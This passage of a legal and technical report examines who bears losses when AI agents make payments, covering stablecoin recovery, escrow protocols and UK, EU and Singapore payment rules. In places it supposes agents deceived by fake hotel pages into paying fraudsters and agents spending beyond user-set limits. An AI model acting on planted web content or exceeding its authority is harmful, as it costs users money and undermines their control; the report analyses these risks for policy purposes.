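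The simplest remedy is a voluntary refund, in which the hotel sends back the 280 USDC, but it needs to know where to send it. If a platform paid from a wallet shared by many customers, a refund to the same address goes to the platform, which then has to credit the right user.

If the hotel refuses, the user can sue. A court can order the hotel to pay $280, or order anyone who controls the USDC to transfer it. But the user first has to identify the recipient, which may be impossible after a theft.

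The user may also have a claim against the company that hosts the wallet, for example if poor security let a thief in. The claim would depend on the wallet's terms and state law. A user who keeps the private key has no hosting company to sue.

### When issuers freeze funds

Circle, which issues USDC, can add an address to a denylist, and the USDC contract then rejects every transfer to or from that address. Circle's published policy is to do this only when the law or a legal order requires it, or when an address threatens the security of the USDC network. Tether, which issues the largest stablecoin, USDT, also freezes tokens at the request of police without a court order. It can destroy frozen tokens and issue replacements.

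A freeze takes only one blockchain transaction. On 8 August 2022, the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a service that hid the origin of crypto payments, and Circle, the issuer of USDC, froze about 75,000 USDC at the listed addresses the same day. A private victim usually waits much longer, because they first have to persuade the police, a court or the issuer to act. Meanwhile, a thief can exchange the USDC within seconds for ETH, which has no issuer to freeze it.

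Freezing a wallet stops the money from moving but does not return it to the victim. It is also poorly suited to ordinary commercial disputes. For example, an issuer is very unlikely to freeze a hotel's wallet over a cancellation policy.

### What the GENIUS Act requires

The U.S. Congress' *GENIUS Act* (2025) requires a stablecoin issuer to hold at least one dollar of reserves for each dollar of tokens and to publish a policy for redeeming tokens promptly. Redemption protects whoever holds the tokens. After the booking, the hotel holds them, so the user has nothing to redeem.

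An issuer must also be technically able to freeze tokens and must comply with any "lawful order" to do so. The Act defines this as a final and valid order from a court or an authorized federal agency that identifies the tokens or accounts with reasonable particularity and is open to review or appeal. The Act sets no general deadline for compliance. Because the definition also refers to requirements issued "under Federal law", it is unclear whether a state court's order in a contract dispute would count.

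The Act has no procedure for payment errors. It does not cap a user's losses from theft, require anyone to investigate a mistaken transfer or give a buyer the right to dispute a purchase. But Congress left state consumer protection law in place, apart from state licensing rules for issuers, so a user can still bring a claim under that law.

The Act takes effect 18 months after its enactment on 18 July 2025, or 120 days after the federal regulators issue final rules, whichever comes first. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, announced its final rule on 21 October 2026. Because 120 days from then falls in February 2027, the 18-month deadline comes first, and the Act takes effect on 18 January 2027. EconoTimes' *GENIUS Act Sets Jan. 18, 2027, Start for Payment Stablecoin Issuer Regime* (2026) gives the same date. According to *OCC Issues Final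 Rule Implementing GENIUS Act Stablecoin Framework* (2026), the OCC's rule covers reserves, redemption, custody and supervision, and leaves sanctions and money laundering to a separate rule.

### Does Regulation E cover a stablecoin wallet?

Regulation E, which limits consumers' losses from unauthorized bank transfers, could fill part of this gap. It applies to electronic transfers of "funds" from a consumer's "account" at a financial institution, which can be a company other than a bank if it holds consumers' accounts. The regulation implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978, which does not define "funds".

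In January 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed interpreting "funds" to include stablecoins and other assets that people use like money, and "account" to include wallets that consumers use to buy things or pay each other. The Bureau withdrew the proposal in May 2025, leaving unsettled what both terms mean in the statute.

In 2023, federal judges in New York accepted in *Rider v. Uphold* that cryptocurrency can count as "funds", but dismissed a claim in *Yuille v. Uphold* because the customer had opened the account to invest. The law covers only accounts opened mainly for personal, family or household purposes. A hosted wallet that a consumer fills with USDC for an agent's shopping fits that description better than a trading account does. If the user keeps the wallet's key, Regulation E is much less likely to apply, because no institution holds the account.

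Even if a court applied Regulation E to the wallet, the rule would mainly help victims of theft. A user who gave the agent access would face the same exception as with a debit card, and would probably still bear the loss from the agent's mistake.

### The rights of an innocent recipient

Article 12 of the Uniform Commercial Code, which most states have adopted since 2022, deals with who owns a digital asset after a transfer. It covers "controllable electronic records", a category that probably includes USDC. A person has control of such a record if they can do all of the following and can show that they are the one with these powers, for example by using a private key:

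- Enjoy substantially all the benefit of the asset.
- Prevent others from enjoying it.
- Transfer control to someone else.

The second and third powers must be exclusive, but people can share them, for example through a wallet that needs two signatures. Limits built into the system do not rule out control either, so Circle's ability to freeze USDC should not prevent a user from having control of it.

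Control matters most after a theft. Under Article 12, someone who obtains control of the asset for value, in good faith and without notice of another person's property claim takes it free of that claim. Suppose a thief uses the agent's key to pay an honest hotel 280 USDC for a room. The hotel gave value and knew nothing of the theft, so it can keep the money, and the user has to pursue the thief. Article 12 would not protect a thief who sent the USDC to their own wallet.

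This protection applies only to property claims. A hotel that falsely described a room as refundable could still owe the user $280 under contract or consumer law.

### Escrow in the Commerce Payments Protocol

Some developers want to hold the money until the seller has delivered, so that nobody has to chase it afterwards. Coinbase and Shopify launched the Commerce Payments Protocol in 2025 to do this with a smart contract that acts as an escrow. Base describes six operations. For the hotel room, they would work like this:

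1. Authorize: the agent's wallet signs the payment terms, and a company called the operator moves 280 USDC from the wallet into escrow.
2. Capture: the operator releases the money to the hotel, all at once or in parts.
3. Charge: the operator authorizes and captures in one transaction, which leaves no holding period.
4. Void: the operator cancels the booking payment and returns whatever it has not captured.
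5. Reclaim: if the authorization expires, the user takes back the uncaptured money without needing the operator.
6. Refund: after a capture, the operator returns money supplied by the hotel or by the operator itself.

The signed terms specify the hotel, the maximum amount and the operator. They also set deadlines for placing the money in escrow, capturing it and refunding it. After the refund deadline, the hotel can still send a refund, but not through the protocol.

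The operator makes the decisions, and the contract cannot check whether the hotel provided a room, so an operator could capture the payment a minute after the booking. Base's *Security*, the protocol's own analysis, explains that a dishonest operator cannot redirect the payment but can refuse to process it, void it too early or take the highest fee the terms allow. Escrow also creates a new risk for the hotel. If Circle blocks the hotel's address after the money enters escrow, the capture fails, even if the hotel has already set the room aside.

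Network fees on Base are typically less than a cent per transaction, so an authorization, a capture and a refund would together cost less than three cents. This excludes the operator's fee and the work of resolving a dispute.

Coinbase's security team reviewed the code three times in March and April 2025, and the security firm Spearbit reviewed it twice. In a later study by You and colleagues, attacks on the one-step charge failed, but the study did not cover refunds or delivery. There is therefore good evidence that the contract moves money as designed, but little about whether operators decide disputes fairly.

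On 13 May 2026, the maintainers of x402 added a version of this escrow to the protocol's specification, based on A1igator's *Add authCapture scheme specification* (2026). An agent can use it only with sellers that support it.

### Delayed fulfillment in the Agentic Settlement Protocol

The escrow contract does not specify when the operator should pay the seller. *Agentic Settlement Protocol* (Mohammadkhani, Khekade and Kakkad, draft of 31 August 2026) proposes rules for this. Its authors work for XDC AI, which would be the operator in the first deployment and earn fees from it.

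Their main concern is timing. A hotel may hold a room for a few hours while it waits for confirmation, and the escrow holds the money for its own period. If the money expires first, the hotel could confirm a room that the user no longer has to pay for. The protocol prevents this with three deadlines:

t_issue + M < t_h ≤ t_e − δ

Here t_issue is the last moment to confirm the room, t_h is when the user can reclaim the money, and t_e is when the hotel releases the room. M is a margin for sending and finalizing the capture, and δ allows for differences between clocks. Suppose the hotel holds the room until 18:00, M is five minutes and δ is 30 seconds. The escrow can last until 17:59:30, so the operator's software must request confirmation before 17:54:30. If the capture still arrives too late, the user gets the money back and the operator must pay the hotel.

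The purchase then goes through these steps:

1. The hotel's system holds the room and returns its expiry time.
2. The agent receives a signed offer with the price, the deadlines and a link to the refund rules.
3. The agent's wallet signs a payment tied to a hash of the offer, and the operator moves the money into escrow.
4. The hotel's system confirms the room, and software run by the operator signs a receipt.
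5. The operator captures the payment. If the hotel cannot confirm, the operator voids it.
6. If the user cancels later, the hotel's system calculates the refund and the operator pays that amount.

What counts as fulfillment depends on the purchase:

| Purchase | What triggers payment to the seller | Time to challenge it |
|---|---|---|
| Assets on a blockchain | An event that the blockchain can verify | None |
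| Travel, shipped orders and confirmed appointments | The operator's signed record of the seller's confirmation | Short, such as 24 hours |
| On-site services, custom orders and invoices | The seller's signed statement | Longer, such as 72 hours |
| Freelance work | The buyer's acceptance or an arbiter's ruling | Until the ruling |

For travel, the seller receives payment when the booking is confirmed, not after the trip. The receipt proves that the operator's software recorded a confirmation, but not that the room will be available for the stay. During the challenge period, the user can take evidence to an arbiter if the deployment has one, and the arbiter can order a refund. After the challenge period, the operator can still refund the user for at least 30 days, or until the hotel's cancellation period ends if that is later.

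The hotel's own system sets the amount of an ordinary refund. If the rate is non-refundable, the correct answer under the protocol is zero.

In the paper's example, a 1.5% fee takes $7.69 from a $512.40 purchase. The same rate would take $4.20 from the hotel's $280. Mohammadkhani and colleagues have not measured a working deployment, but they plan to test one by deliberately causing failures such as lost connections, duplicate refunds and late captures.

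### Payment tied to proof of execution in A402

For a digital service, software can sometimes make payment and delivery inseparable. Li and colleagues designed A402 for this in March 2026. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that can prove which program it is running. An agent buying weather forecasts would use it as follows:

1. The agent's deposit goes into a payment channel, an arrangement that lets two parties update their balances without a blockchain transaction each time.
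2. A program called the vault requests a forecast and sets aside its price.
3. The weather service produces the forecast inside its protected environment and encrypts it with a secret number, t. It sends the vault the encrypted forecast and an incomplete payment signature.
4. The vault checks the incomplete signature and signs a conditional payment.
5. The service reveals t to collect the money, and the vault uses t to decrypt the forecast.

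The last step works because the service completes its signature by adding t to the incomplete signature ŝ, which gives s = ŝ + t. When the service puts s on the blockchain to claim the payment, the vault can subtract ŝ and recover t, so the service cannot collect the money without also revealing the forecast.

Nobody judges the quality of the forecast. The hardware proves that the agreed program ran, but a program can run correctly on bad data. If the parties disagree about the channel's final balance, the blockchain accepts the most recent valid record submitted during a dispute period.

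Opening and closing a channel cost $3.35 at the Ethereum prices Li and colleagues assumed, compared with $95.02 for 100 separate x402 payments. Closing it without the other side's cooperation cost about $4.60 to $4.70. The comparison overstates the savings for most users, because 100 payments on Base cost about 7 cents. A channel would also cost less on Base. According to Li and colleagues' gas figures, a channel uses less gas than separate payments from the third request on.

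The tests ran on local Ethereum and Bitcoin networks, with a 200-millisecond delay in place of a real service. The system handled up to 2,875 requests per second, and a typical request took about 0.35 seconds. The protocol's protection against cheating depends on secure hardware, and the researchers excluded attacks that leak secrets from the hardware.

### The hotel booking with and without escrow

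If the agent books the non-refundable room by direct transfer, the hotel receives the 280 USDC within seconds, and the user can recover it only if the hotel agrees or a court orders it. With escrow, the user may have time to notice the mistake and object before the operator pays the hotel. But the user cannot withdraw the money on their own until the authorization expires, and if the non-refundable terms were clear, the operator has good reason to pay the hotel.

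Escrow helps more if the hotel never confirms the booking, because the money goes back automatically or when the user reclaims it. If the hotel confirms and then has no room in June, the result depends on when the operator captured the payment. The guest would be protected if the operator held the payment until check-in, but the hotel would have to wait months for its money. If the operator captures it on confirmation, the guest has to rely on a refund.

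The three designs cover the five kinds of failure very unevenly:

| Failure | Commerce Payments Protocol | Agentic Settlement Protocol | A402 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen credentials | The operator can void the payment if it learns of the theft in time, but a thief can avoid escrow | The same | Not covered |
| Manipulated agent | Only if the operator agrees to return the money | Only if the refund rules allow it or an arbiter orders it | Not covered |
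| Misjudgment within limits | The same as for a manipulated agent | Only if the refund rules allow it | Not covered |
| Software error | Blocks reuse of one payment, but not a second signed payment | Recognizes retries of the same purchase, but not a second order | Does not charge for a failed request, but charges for a repeated one |
| Seller who does not deliver | Covered if the operator waits for delivery before paying | Covered until confirmation, then subject to a challenge or refund | Covered for results that a program can produce |

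A402 does not apply to the hotel at all, since no computer can prove that a guest slept in a room.

### Why tiny payments need a different remedy

Someone has to read the evidence in a dispute about a hotel room. If a support worker earns $18 an hour and spends ten minutes on each case, each dispute costs $3 in wages. This is about 1% of the price of the room but 600 times the price of a half-cent forecast.

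A weather service that limited its spending on disputes to 10% of revenue could afford to review only one payment in 6,000. Automating the reviews would remove the labor but not the network fee. A single charge through the Commerce Payments Protocol costs $0.00138, as measured by You and colleagues, which is 28% of the forecast's price before any refund.

For payments this small, avoiding the need for a refund is cheaper than processing one. The agent can keep a small balance in its wallet and stop buying from a service that fails to deliver. A402 avoids charging for requests that return nothing. Sellers that bill in batches could also remove failed requests before settling. Disputing many purchases together can still make sense. For example, 10,000 forecasts cost $50, enough to justify a $3 review of the whole account.

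## How do the United Kingdom, the European Union and Singapore treat payments made by agents?

British and EU payment law both come from the EU's second Payment Services Directive of 2015, which Britain implemented through its Payment Services Regulations 2017 before leaving the EU. Neither the directive nor the British regulations mention AI agents. Singapore's central bank has proposed checks designed for agents, but banks do not have to adopt them.

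### Consent and refunds in Britain

Under the 2017 Regulations, a payment is authorized only if the payer consented to it, or to a series of payments that includes it. The payer must consent in a form agreed with the bank. A standing permission for an agent could therefore count as consent if the payer's agreement with the bank allows it.

When a user denies authorizing a payment, the bank must prove that it authenticated the payment, recorded it accurately and had no technical fault. A record that someone used the card or password does not necessarily prove that the user consented. If the payment was unauthorized, the bank must normally refund it by the end of the next business day. After a theft, the user usually owes nothing for an online purchase and at most £35 for other payments, but the £35 limit does not apply if the user was grossly careless with a password.

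The Regulations have no equivalent of the US rule that makes consumers liable when someone they gave a card to exceeds their instructions. If the user's bank has a record of the user's permission to spend up to £300 on hotels and the agent spends £900, the bank would struggle to prove that the user consented to the payment. If the limit appears only in the user's chat with the agent, the bank can argue that the user consented to whatever the agent bought with the card.

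Consent is also in question when an agent slightly exceeds its spending limit. The notes in Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on Agentic Payments and the Emerging Regulatory Landscape* (2026) mention an agent with a £200 limit that finds the product for £202. If the agent buys it, on a strict reading the whole £202 payment would lack consent, not just the extra £2.

Disputes are harder to resolve when the agent stays within its limits. *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* (2026), an article by the UK law firm Ashfords, gives the example of an agent that misreads an update and pays a genuine invoice twice. Ashfords would ask whether the agent acted within the substance of its authority, which is a sensible test for a court. But a bank has to classify the payment as authorized or unauthorized, usually without seeing the conversation needed to apply that test.

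### Does deceiving an agent count as deceiving its user?

Under UK law, a payment can be authorized even if a criminal tricked the payer into making it. In *Philipp v Barclays* (2023), the Supreme Court held that the bank had no duty to refuse a customer's clear instruction to send £700,000 abroad, although fraudsters had deceived her.

A separate scheme has covered many of these losses since October 2024. It applies to consumers, very small businesses and charities that send money between UK accounts by bank transfer. It does not cover card or stablecoin payments. The sending bank reimburses the victim up to £85,000 and recovers half from the receiving firm (Freshfields, 2026). The bank can usually deduct up to £100 from a claim, so a user who lost £280 might get back £180.

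According to the UK's Financial Conduct Authority and Payment Systems Regulator, victims recovered 88% of the money lost to scams covered by the scheme in its first ten months. Firms closed 83% of claims within five business days.

The scheme's definition of a scam requires someone to manipulate, deceive or persuade a consumer into sending the money. But a criminal could set up a fake hotel website, and a user's agent could read it and transfer £280 without the user ever seeing the site.

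The user can argue that the agent is only a tool, so the false page deceived the user through it, and that the user meant to pay a real hotel but the money went to someone else. The bank can reply that the definition refers to a consumer and that only software acted on the page. Under the scheme, consumers should also take account of their bank's scam warnings, but this makes little sense if only the agent received them.

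Criminal law once had a similar problem, because courts doubted that a machine could be deceived. The Fraud Act 2006 solved it by allowing a false statement submitted to a machine to count as a false representation. The reimbursement scheme has no such provision. Reimbursing the user would fit the scheme's purpose, but a bank would have a plausible argument for refusing. The law firm Pinsent Masons thinks the scheme will probably need to be extended to cover manipulated agents.

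Banks may resist an extension. Freshfields warns that their total exposure could be significant because agents can authorize payments so quickly, and suggests that banks agree to share the risk with agent developers.

If an attacker takes over the agent and chooses the recipient and amount, the user may do better by arguing that the payment was unauthorized, because the ordinary refund duty has no £85,000 cap and the user does not have to show that anyone was deceived.

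### The Treasury's consultation

The UK government's *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (2026) ran from 14 July to 6 October. It acknowledges that the 2017 Regulations predate AI and "may not fully facilitate" its use. In Question 15, the Treasury asks, without proposing an answer, how the Regulations need to adapt to agents, including whether the rules on authentication, consent and liability for unauthorized payments need updating.

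The consultation also says the government will remove the detailed authentication rules from legislation so that the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) can replace them with more flexible ones. The government also plans a new right for variable recurring payments, which are repeated bank transfers whose amounts can change. Under one version, a bank would have to let a regulated payment company lodge a mandate with it for a series of payments.

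That would suit agents well, because the bank would hold the user's permission and could check payments against it.

The government also intends to regulate stablecoins as a means of payment, which British law does not yet do. Payment companies could use the same categories of license for ordinary money and stablecoins, but would need extra permission from the FCA for stablecoins. The plan covers stablecoins issued in the UK, and could later cover those from countries whose rules the Treasury recognizes as achieving similar results. USDC issued in the United States would stay outside UK payment regulation unless the Treasury recognized the US rules.

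The consultation asks whether the existing conduct rules suit stablecoins, so it is not settled whether a user with a hosted wallet would get the same refund rights as a bank customer.

On the same day, the UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* (2026) reported that companies were very uncertain about liability and consent. It recommended that industry lead in developing standards for liability, agent identity and authentication, with legislation where necessary. UK Finance, the banking trade body, had earlier favoured applying existing rules to agents over making new law in *Agentic AI and Regulatory Challenges* (2025), its reply to a different consultation.

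The law firm Linklaters expected the Treasury to respond before the end of 2026 and then spend about two years preparing legislation and rules with the FCA. On that timetable, the 2017 Regulations would govern most disputes over agents' payments until about the end of 2028.

### What the FCA expects now

The FCA has moved faster than the Treasury but has not changed who bears a loss. In March it said it would consider whether agents' payments need new regulation, according to Payment Expert's *FCA eyes rule change as agentic AI comes to payments* (2026). Its *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026) followed in July. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the review recommends that the FCA develop a trusted framework for agents and that their authority be limited, revocable and verifiable. By October the FCA was planning a framework that covers identity,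 delegated authority, accountability and execution, according to PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026).

In late November the FCA published its expectations in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) explains that regulated firms remain responsible for the AI systems they use, even if another company supplies them. Firms should also prepare for customers who use agents by working out how to recognize an agent, what it has permission to do and how a customer can get help when it makes a mistake. The FCA asked firms to consider whether they should accept payments instructed by an agent or from a wallet that an agent controls.

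Agent providers may need a license too. According to Albu, the FCA warned that companies that call themselves technology providers may still need authorization. A provider whose agent starts transfers from users' bank accounts could be offering a payment initiation service. According to another article by Addleshaw Goddard, companies licensed for that service stay responsible for what their systems do, although it is unclear who has "initiated" a payment when an agent acts alone. If the payment was unauthorized, the user can claim a refund from the bank, which can seek compensation from the payment company if that company was at fault.

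*FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (O’Hanlon, 2026) reported on 30 November that the regulator had also outlined good and poor practice and wanted clear limits on agents.

### Why a standing mandate fits strong customer authentication poorly

EU law requires strong customer authentication for most online payments that the payer starts. The UK has kept similar rules for now. The payer has to pass independent checks from two of three categories: something they know, such as a password; something they have, such as a phone; and something they are, such as a fingerprint.

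For an online payment, the user must also see the amount and the payee. The bank generates a code that works only for that amount and payee. This is called dynamic linking. A user who approves €280 for one hotel has therefore not approved €290 for that hotel, or €280 for another.

When a user authorises an agent to book any refundable room under €300, there is no final amount or payee to show the user. Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI and the rewiring of payment regulation* also raises the question of whether the bank is checking the consumer's identity or the agent's delegated authority when an agent pays. The agent can prove that it holds a key, but it has no fingerprint, and using the owner's stored password does not show that the owner is present.

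The rules leave some room for payments without a fresh check:

- Small payments: the bank can skip the check for payments of up to €30, until the user has made five in a row or spent €100 in total, depending on which limit the bank uses. An agent that buys half-cent forecasts would reach the first limit almost at once and the second after 20,000 purchases.
- Repeated payments: the user authenticates the first payment, and later ones must have the same amount and payee.
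- Trusted payees: the user can put a hotel on a list at their bank, which helps only if the user already knows which hotel the agent will choose.
- Low-risk payments: a payment company with low enough fraud rates can skip the check for payments of up to €500 that look safe.
- Payments started by the seller: the user authenticates a mandate with one seller, which can then charge different amounts later.

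The low-risk exemption suits the hotel booking best, because neither the hotel nor the price has to be known in advance. But the payment companies decide whether to use it, so it may not be available. The last option works if the agent books through a platform the user has already chosen, but not if it searches the whole web.

A payment that is exempt from strong authentication still needs the user's consent. If the bank skips authentication and the payment turns out to be unauthorized, the user owes nothing unless they acted fraudulently. Banks therefore have a reason to ask the user to authenticate even when an exemption applies, which defeats the purpose of an agent that shops alone.

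### Visa's European trials

Visa (2026) announced in July that agents had made live purchases from independent sellers in Europe, including the travel site lastminute.com. More than 30 card issuers took part, among them Barclays, BBVA and ING. The agents browsed, selected items and started the purchases within limits the cardholder had set. Sellers could recognize the agents through Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and its directory.

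Visa secured every purchase with a payment passkey, a private key on the user's device that the user typically unlocks with a fingerprint, face scan or PIN. A passkey can meet the two-factor requirement because the device is one factor and the fingerprint, face scan or PIN is the other. Visa says each payment was linked to a verified user and to that user's explicit instruction.

The announcement leaves open whether users approved the final price and seller or only gave an instruction in advance. If they approved the price and seller, the trials show that an agent can fill a basket for a person who then pays in the usual way. The trials would be much stronger evidence that a standing mandate can satisfy dynamic linking if users only gave an instruction in advance. Visa published no figures for the number of purchases, mistakes or disputes, and lastminute.com's chief executive called it "early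 days".

### The new EU Payment Services Regulation

The EU plans to replace much of the 2015 directive with a Payment Services Regulation that applies directly in every member state. Its institutions reached an agreement in November 2025, which the Treasury's consultation still called provisional in July 2026. Linklaters described the EU as poised to finalize the changes. Under the European Commission's 2023 proposal, the Regulation would apply 18 months after it enters into force. On that schedule, it could not apply before 2028.

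The proposal has no special rules for AI agents, but two of its changes could affect them. One would give consumers eight weeks to claim an unconditional refund of payments that a seller starts under a mandate, a right they already have for direct debits in euros. If the final text keeps this right, a user could recover €280 from a booking platform without proving that the agent made a mistake, although the platform could still sue for the money.

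The other would make banks reimburse customers deceived by a criminal posing as their bank. It would leave the same uncertainty as the British scheme when the criminal deceives the customer's agent instead. It would not cover a payment to a fake hotel, because the criminal is not posing as a bank.

### Stablecoins under the EU's crypto-asset rules

The EU's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation treats a stablecoin tied to a single official currency as electronic money. Only an authorized bank or electronic money institution can issue one in the EU, and holders can redeem it at face value at any time. Circle issues USDC there through a French company.

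Because these tokens are electronic money, the payment directive can also apply to a company that holds and transfers them for customers. The European Banking Authority advised in June 2025 that such companies would need a payment license from March 2026. Payments that an agent makes from a hosted wallet may therefore require strong customer authentication, which raises the same difficulty over standing mandates. If a thief empties the wallet, the user has a good argument for a refund. The company would have to pay it from its own funds, because the blockchain transfer cannot be reversed.

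If the user holds the wallet's key, no payment company handles the payment, so nobody has a duty to authenticate or refund it. For hosted wallets, EU rules also require crypto companies to send the payer's and recipient's details with transfers of any size, while the threshold in the United States is $3,000. According to Clifford Chance's notes, these companies carry out identity checks equivalent to those of banks, which reassures sellers.

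### The hotel room under British and EU law

Suppose the room costs £280 in Britain or €280 in the EU, and the agent pays without the user approving the final booking. The likely results are:

| What happened | British credit card | British bank transfer | EU card |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent misread accurate cancellation terms | The user | The user | The user |
| The hotel's page falsely described the room as refundable | The hotel or the card issuer | The user at first, with a claim against the hotel | The hotel, if a chargeback succeeds |
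| A fake hotel's page deceived the agent | The card issuer or the seller's bank | The banks, if deceiving an agent counts. Otherwise the user | The seller's bank, if a chargeback succeeds |
| A thief used the agent's credentials | The card issuer or the hotel | The user's bank, unless the user was grossly careless | The bank or the hotel, except for up to €50 in some cases |

In the first row, the user would have a stronger case if the consent on record at the bank covered only refundable rooms, because the booking would then fall outside it.

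British credit cards give the strongest protection against a dishonest hotel. Under section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act 1974, the card issuer shares the seller's liability for a false description or broken contract if the item cost more than £100 and no more than £30,000. The claim depends on a direct link between the issuer and the seller, so the user may lose it if the agent provider charges the card and then pays the hotel itself.

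British and EU law also let a payer recover an authorized card payment if the authorization did not state the exact amount and the charge was more than the payer could reasonably expect. The payer has eight weeks to ask for the refund. A £280 room would not qualify if the user had set a £300 limit, but a £900 room might if the user had set no limit. The result could depend on whether the authorization is the user's original request, which left the amount open, or the checkout that the agent completed, which stated it exactly.

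British and EU consumers can return most goods bought online within 14 days without giving a reason, so a user who dislikes a laptop their agent bought can usually send it back without proving that the agent exceeded its authority. Hotel bookings for specific dates are exempt, so this right does not help the user with the non-refundable room. The UK's competition regulator confirmed in March 2026 that existing consumer law applies to purchases through AI agents, according to The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail*.

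### Singapore's checks before payment

On 3 July 2026, the Monetary Authority of Singapore published a white paper called *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime*, or SAFR. It developed the proposal with eight companies, including HSBC, Circle, Mastercard and Visa. PYMNTS's *Your Bank’s AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip* (2026) describes four parts:

1. An identity layer confirms what the agent is and what it has permission to do.
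2. A repository holds the rules that apply to that agent.
3. An engine checks each proposed action against the rules before the agent carries it out.
4. An audit log records every decision.

The engine can allow an action, allow it but flag it for review, pause it until a person approves, or refuse it. In the hotel example, a bank could allow bookings up to $200 automatically and pause anything above that, so a person would see the $280 room before any money moved. The pause would restore the final check that an unattended purchase lacks, but only for payments the rules select.

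SAFR is meant for more than shopping, and Fintech News Singapore lists trading orders and credit approvals among the actions it covers. According to Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents*, the framework keeps agents within limits set by financial institutions. This suits a bank's own agent but is harder to apply to a consumer's shopping agent, because the bank would first have to obtain the consumer's instructions from another company.

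The framework is not regulatory guidance or a supervisory expectation, as the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) points out, so banks are not required to follow it. The central bank told parliament in August that its broader AI risk guidelines, which it was still finalizing, would also cover agents.

An audit log would help show whether a bank had followed its own rules, but it would not determine who pays. Since December 2024, a separate framework in Singapore has required a bank or telecoms company to pay for some phishing losses if it failed in specified duties. The framework covers payments that the customer did not authorize, so it would not help a user whose own agent booked the wrong room.

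## Who should bear the loss when an agent chooses badly?

When a genuine agent makes a bad purchase, existing rules usually leave the loss with its user, and some US banks are writing contracts to keep it that way. Some proposals would move the loss to the agent provider, the seller or the bank, or spread it through insurance. The $280 hotel room is a hard case for all these proposals because nobody stole anything, the hotel supplied the room it described and the bank paid the right amount.

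### The user pays

In November 2026, major US banks were updating their terms to make customers fully liable for incorrect transfers by AI assistants, according to The Korea Daily's *AI Banking Liability* (2026). Michelle (2026) reported the same warning in *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes*.

The best argument for making the user bear the loss is that the user chose to delegate. The user picked the agent, gave it access to the money, and benefits when it works. The user also knows what they want and can lower the spending limit or go back to approving each purchase. The rule is also easy to apply, because the bank only has to show that the user gave the agent access, and nobody has to find out why the agent made that purchase.

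The user can't inspect or repair the model. Someone who makes 20 purchases a year through an agent can't tell whether the agent goes wrong once in 1,000 purchases or once in 50. Ashfords warns that people would find it hard to trust these services if they bore the risk of every payment the system permits.

PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reported on 8 December that the state was examining whether the banks' terms are unfair. Goodwin reads Regulation E as treating a payment as authorized if the user gave the agent access. Under that reading, users would still bear many of these losses even if California made the banks drop the terms.

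### The agent provider pays

A New York enforcement attorney argued in November 2026 that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions, according to PYMNTS. The attorney was speaking at the annual conference of The Clearing House, a payments company owned by large banks. Banks have an interest in that argument because they might otherwise bear the loss.

There is a good argument for making the agent's provider bear the loss. The provider can see both the user's request and the resulting purchase, while a bank may see only what the agent spent. The provider can also look for the same mistake across millions of purchases and protect every user with one fix.

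The attorney's rule would cover the hotel room if the user typed "refundable", but not if the user asked for a nice hotel and found it dull. Ashfords thinks that holding providers responsible for every unexpected outcome could make useful automation uneconomic.

A broad rule would also encourage false claims. Someone whose plans change has a reason to claim they wanted a refundable room, and if the provider can't prove otherwise, it is in effect insuring its customers against changes of plan. Some agents also have no separate provider to pay. For example, a developer who runs a free model on a home computer is both the principal and the provider.

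### The seller or the bank pays

Sellers already bear some of these losses through chargebacks. The Merchant Risk Council's *2026 the year of the AI agent buying spree* predicts that agents will increase chargebacks mainly through honest mistakes and buyer's remorse, such as an order in the wrong size, rather than traditional fraud.

The case for making the hotel pay is that it can publish its cancellation terms in a form that software reads reliably. It may also lose little. If the guest cancels in March and the hotel resells the June room for $280, it can refund the guest and be no worse off. But the hotel described the room accurately and never saw the user's instructions. If it has to pay anyway, it may turn agents away. Davis Wright Tremaine expects merchants to block or limit agents if chargebacks rise and merchants cannot prove that a purchase was authorized.

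The closest precedent for banks is Britain's reimbursement scheme, which makes them refund many scam victims who authorized the payment themselves. Banks have the money and the complaints staff to refund people quickly, and could then recover the loss from whoever was at fault. Oxford Law Blogs (2026) points out that when a fraudster deceives an agent, the user exercises no meaningful judgment at the moment of payment. It warns that without reform, consumer, payment and product law could all fail to cover these losses, leaving consumers or payment companies to bear them.

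That argument is about fraud, and it is weaker when an agent chooses badly without being scammed. A bank can check a payment for signs of a scam, but a $280 payment to a real hotel looks normal. A bank that had to pay for such bookings could refuse to let agents use its cards.

### Who can prevent the mistake most cheaply?

Wagman wants the parties to settle liability in advance, for example by asking who can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. Lawyers call this party the "cheapest cost avoider", and making it bear the loss gives it a reason to take precautions. The idea comes from the economics of law, where the legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed it in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970).

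Suppose an agent makes a $280 error in one of every 1,000 bookings. Reviewing a booking costs the user $1 in time, and an automatic check costs the provider 5 cents. These numbers are invented. The first three rows of the table assume that a review or a check catches every error.

| Precaution | Cost per 1,000 bookings | Remaining losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $280 | $280 |
| The user reviews every booking | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
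| The provider checks every booking | $50 | $0 | $50 |
| The provider's check catches 60% of errors | $50 | $112 | $162 |
| The provider's check catches 10% of errors | $50 | $252 | $302 |

The average loss is 28 cents a booking, so a user who bears it has no good reason to spend $1 on a review. The provider has no reason to run its check either, because the check would cost $50 and save it nothing. The error therefore happens and costs $280 in total. If the provider bears the loss, it will spend $50 to avoid paying $280.

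Users who bear the loss could pay the provider an extra 5 cents for the check, but they would struggle to tell whether the provider had run it or how well it worked.

The answer depends on the size of the purchase. In Wagman's example of a $5,000 family holiday, the same error rate would cause an average loss of $5 if each error wasted the whole price. A $1 review would be worth adding if the provider's check missed more than a fifth of the errors. This is a good reason to let agents buy cheap things alone but have them ask before buying expensive ones.

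### What if the check misses some errors?

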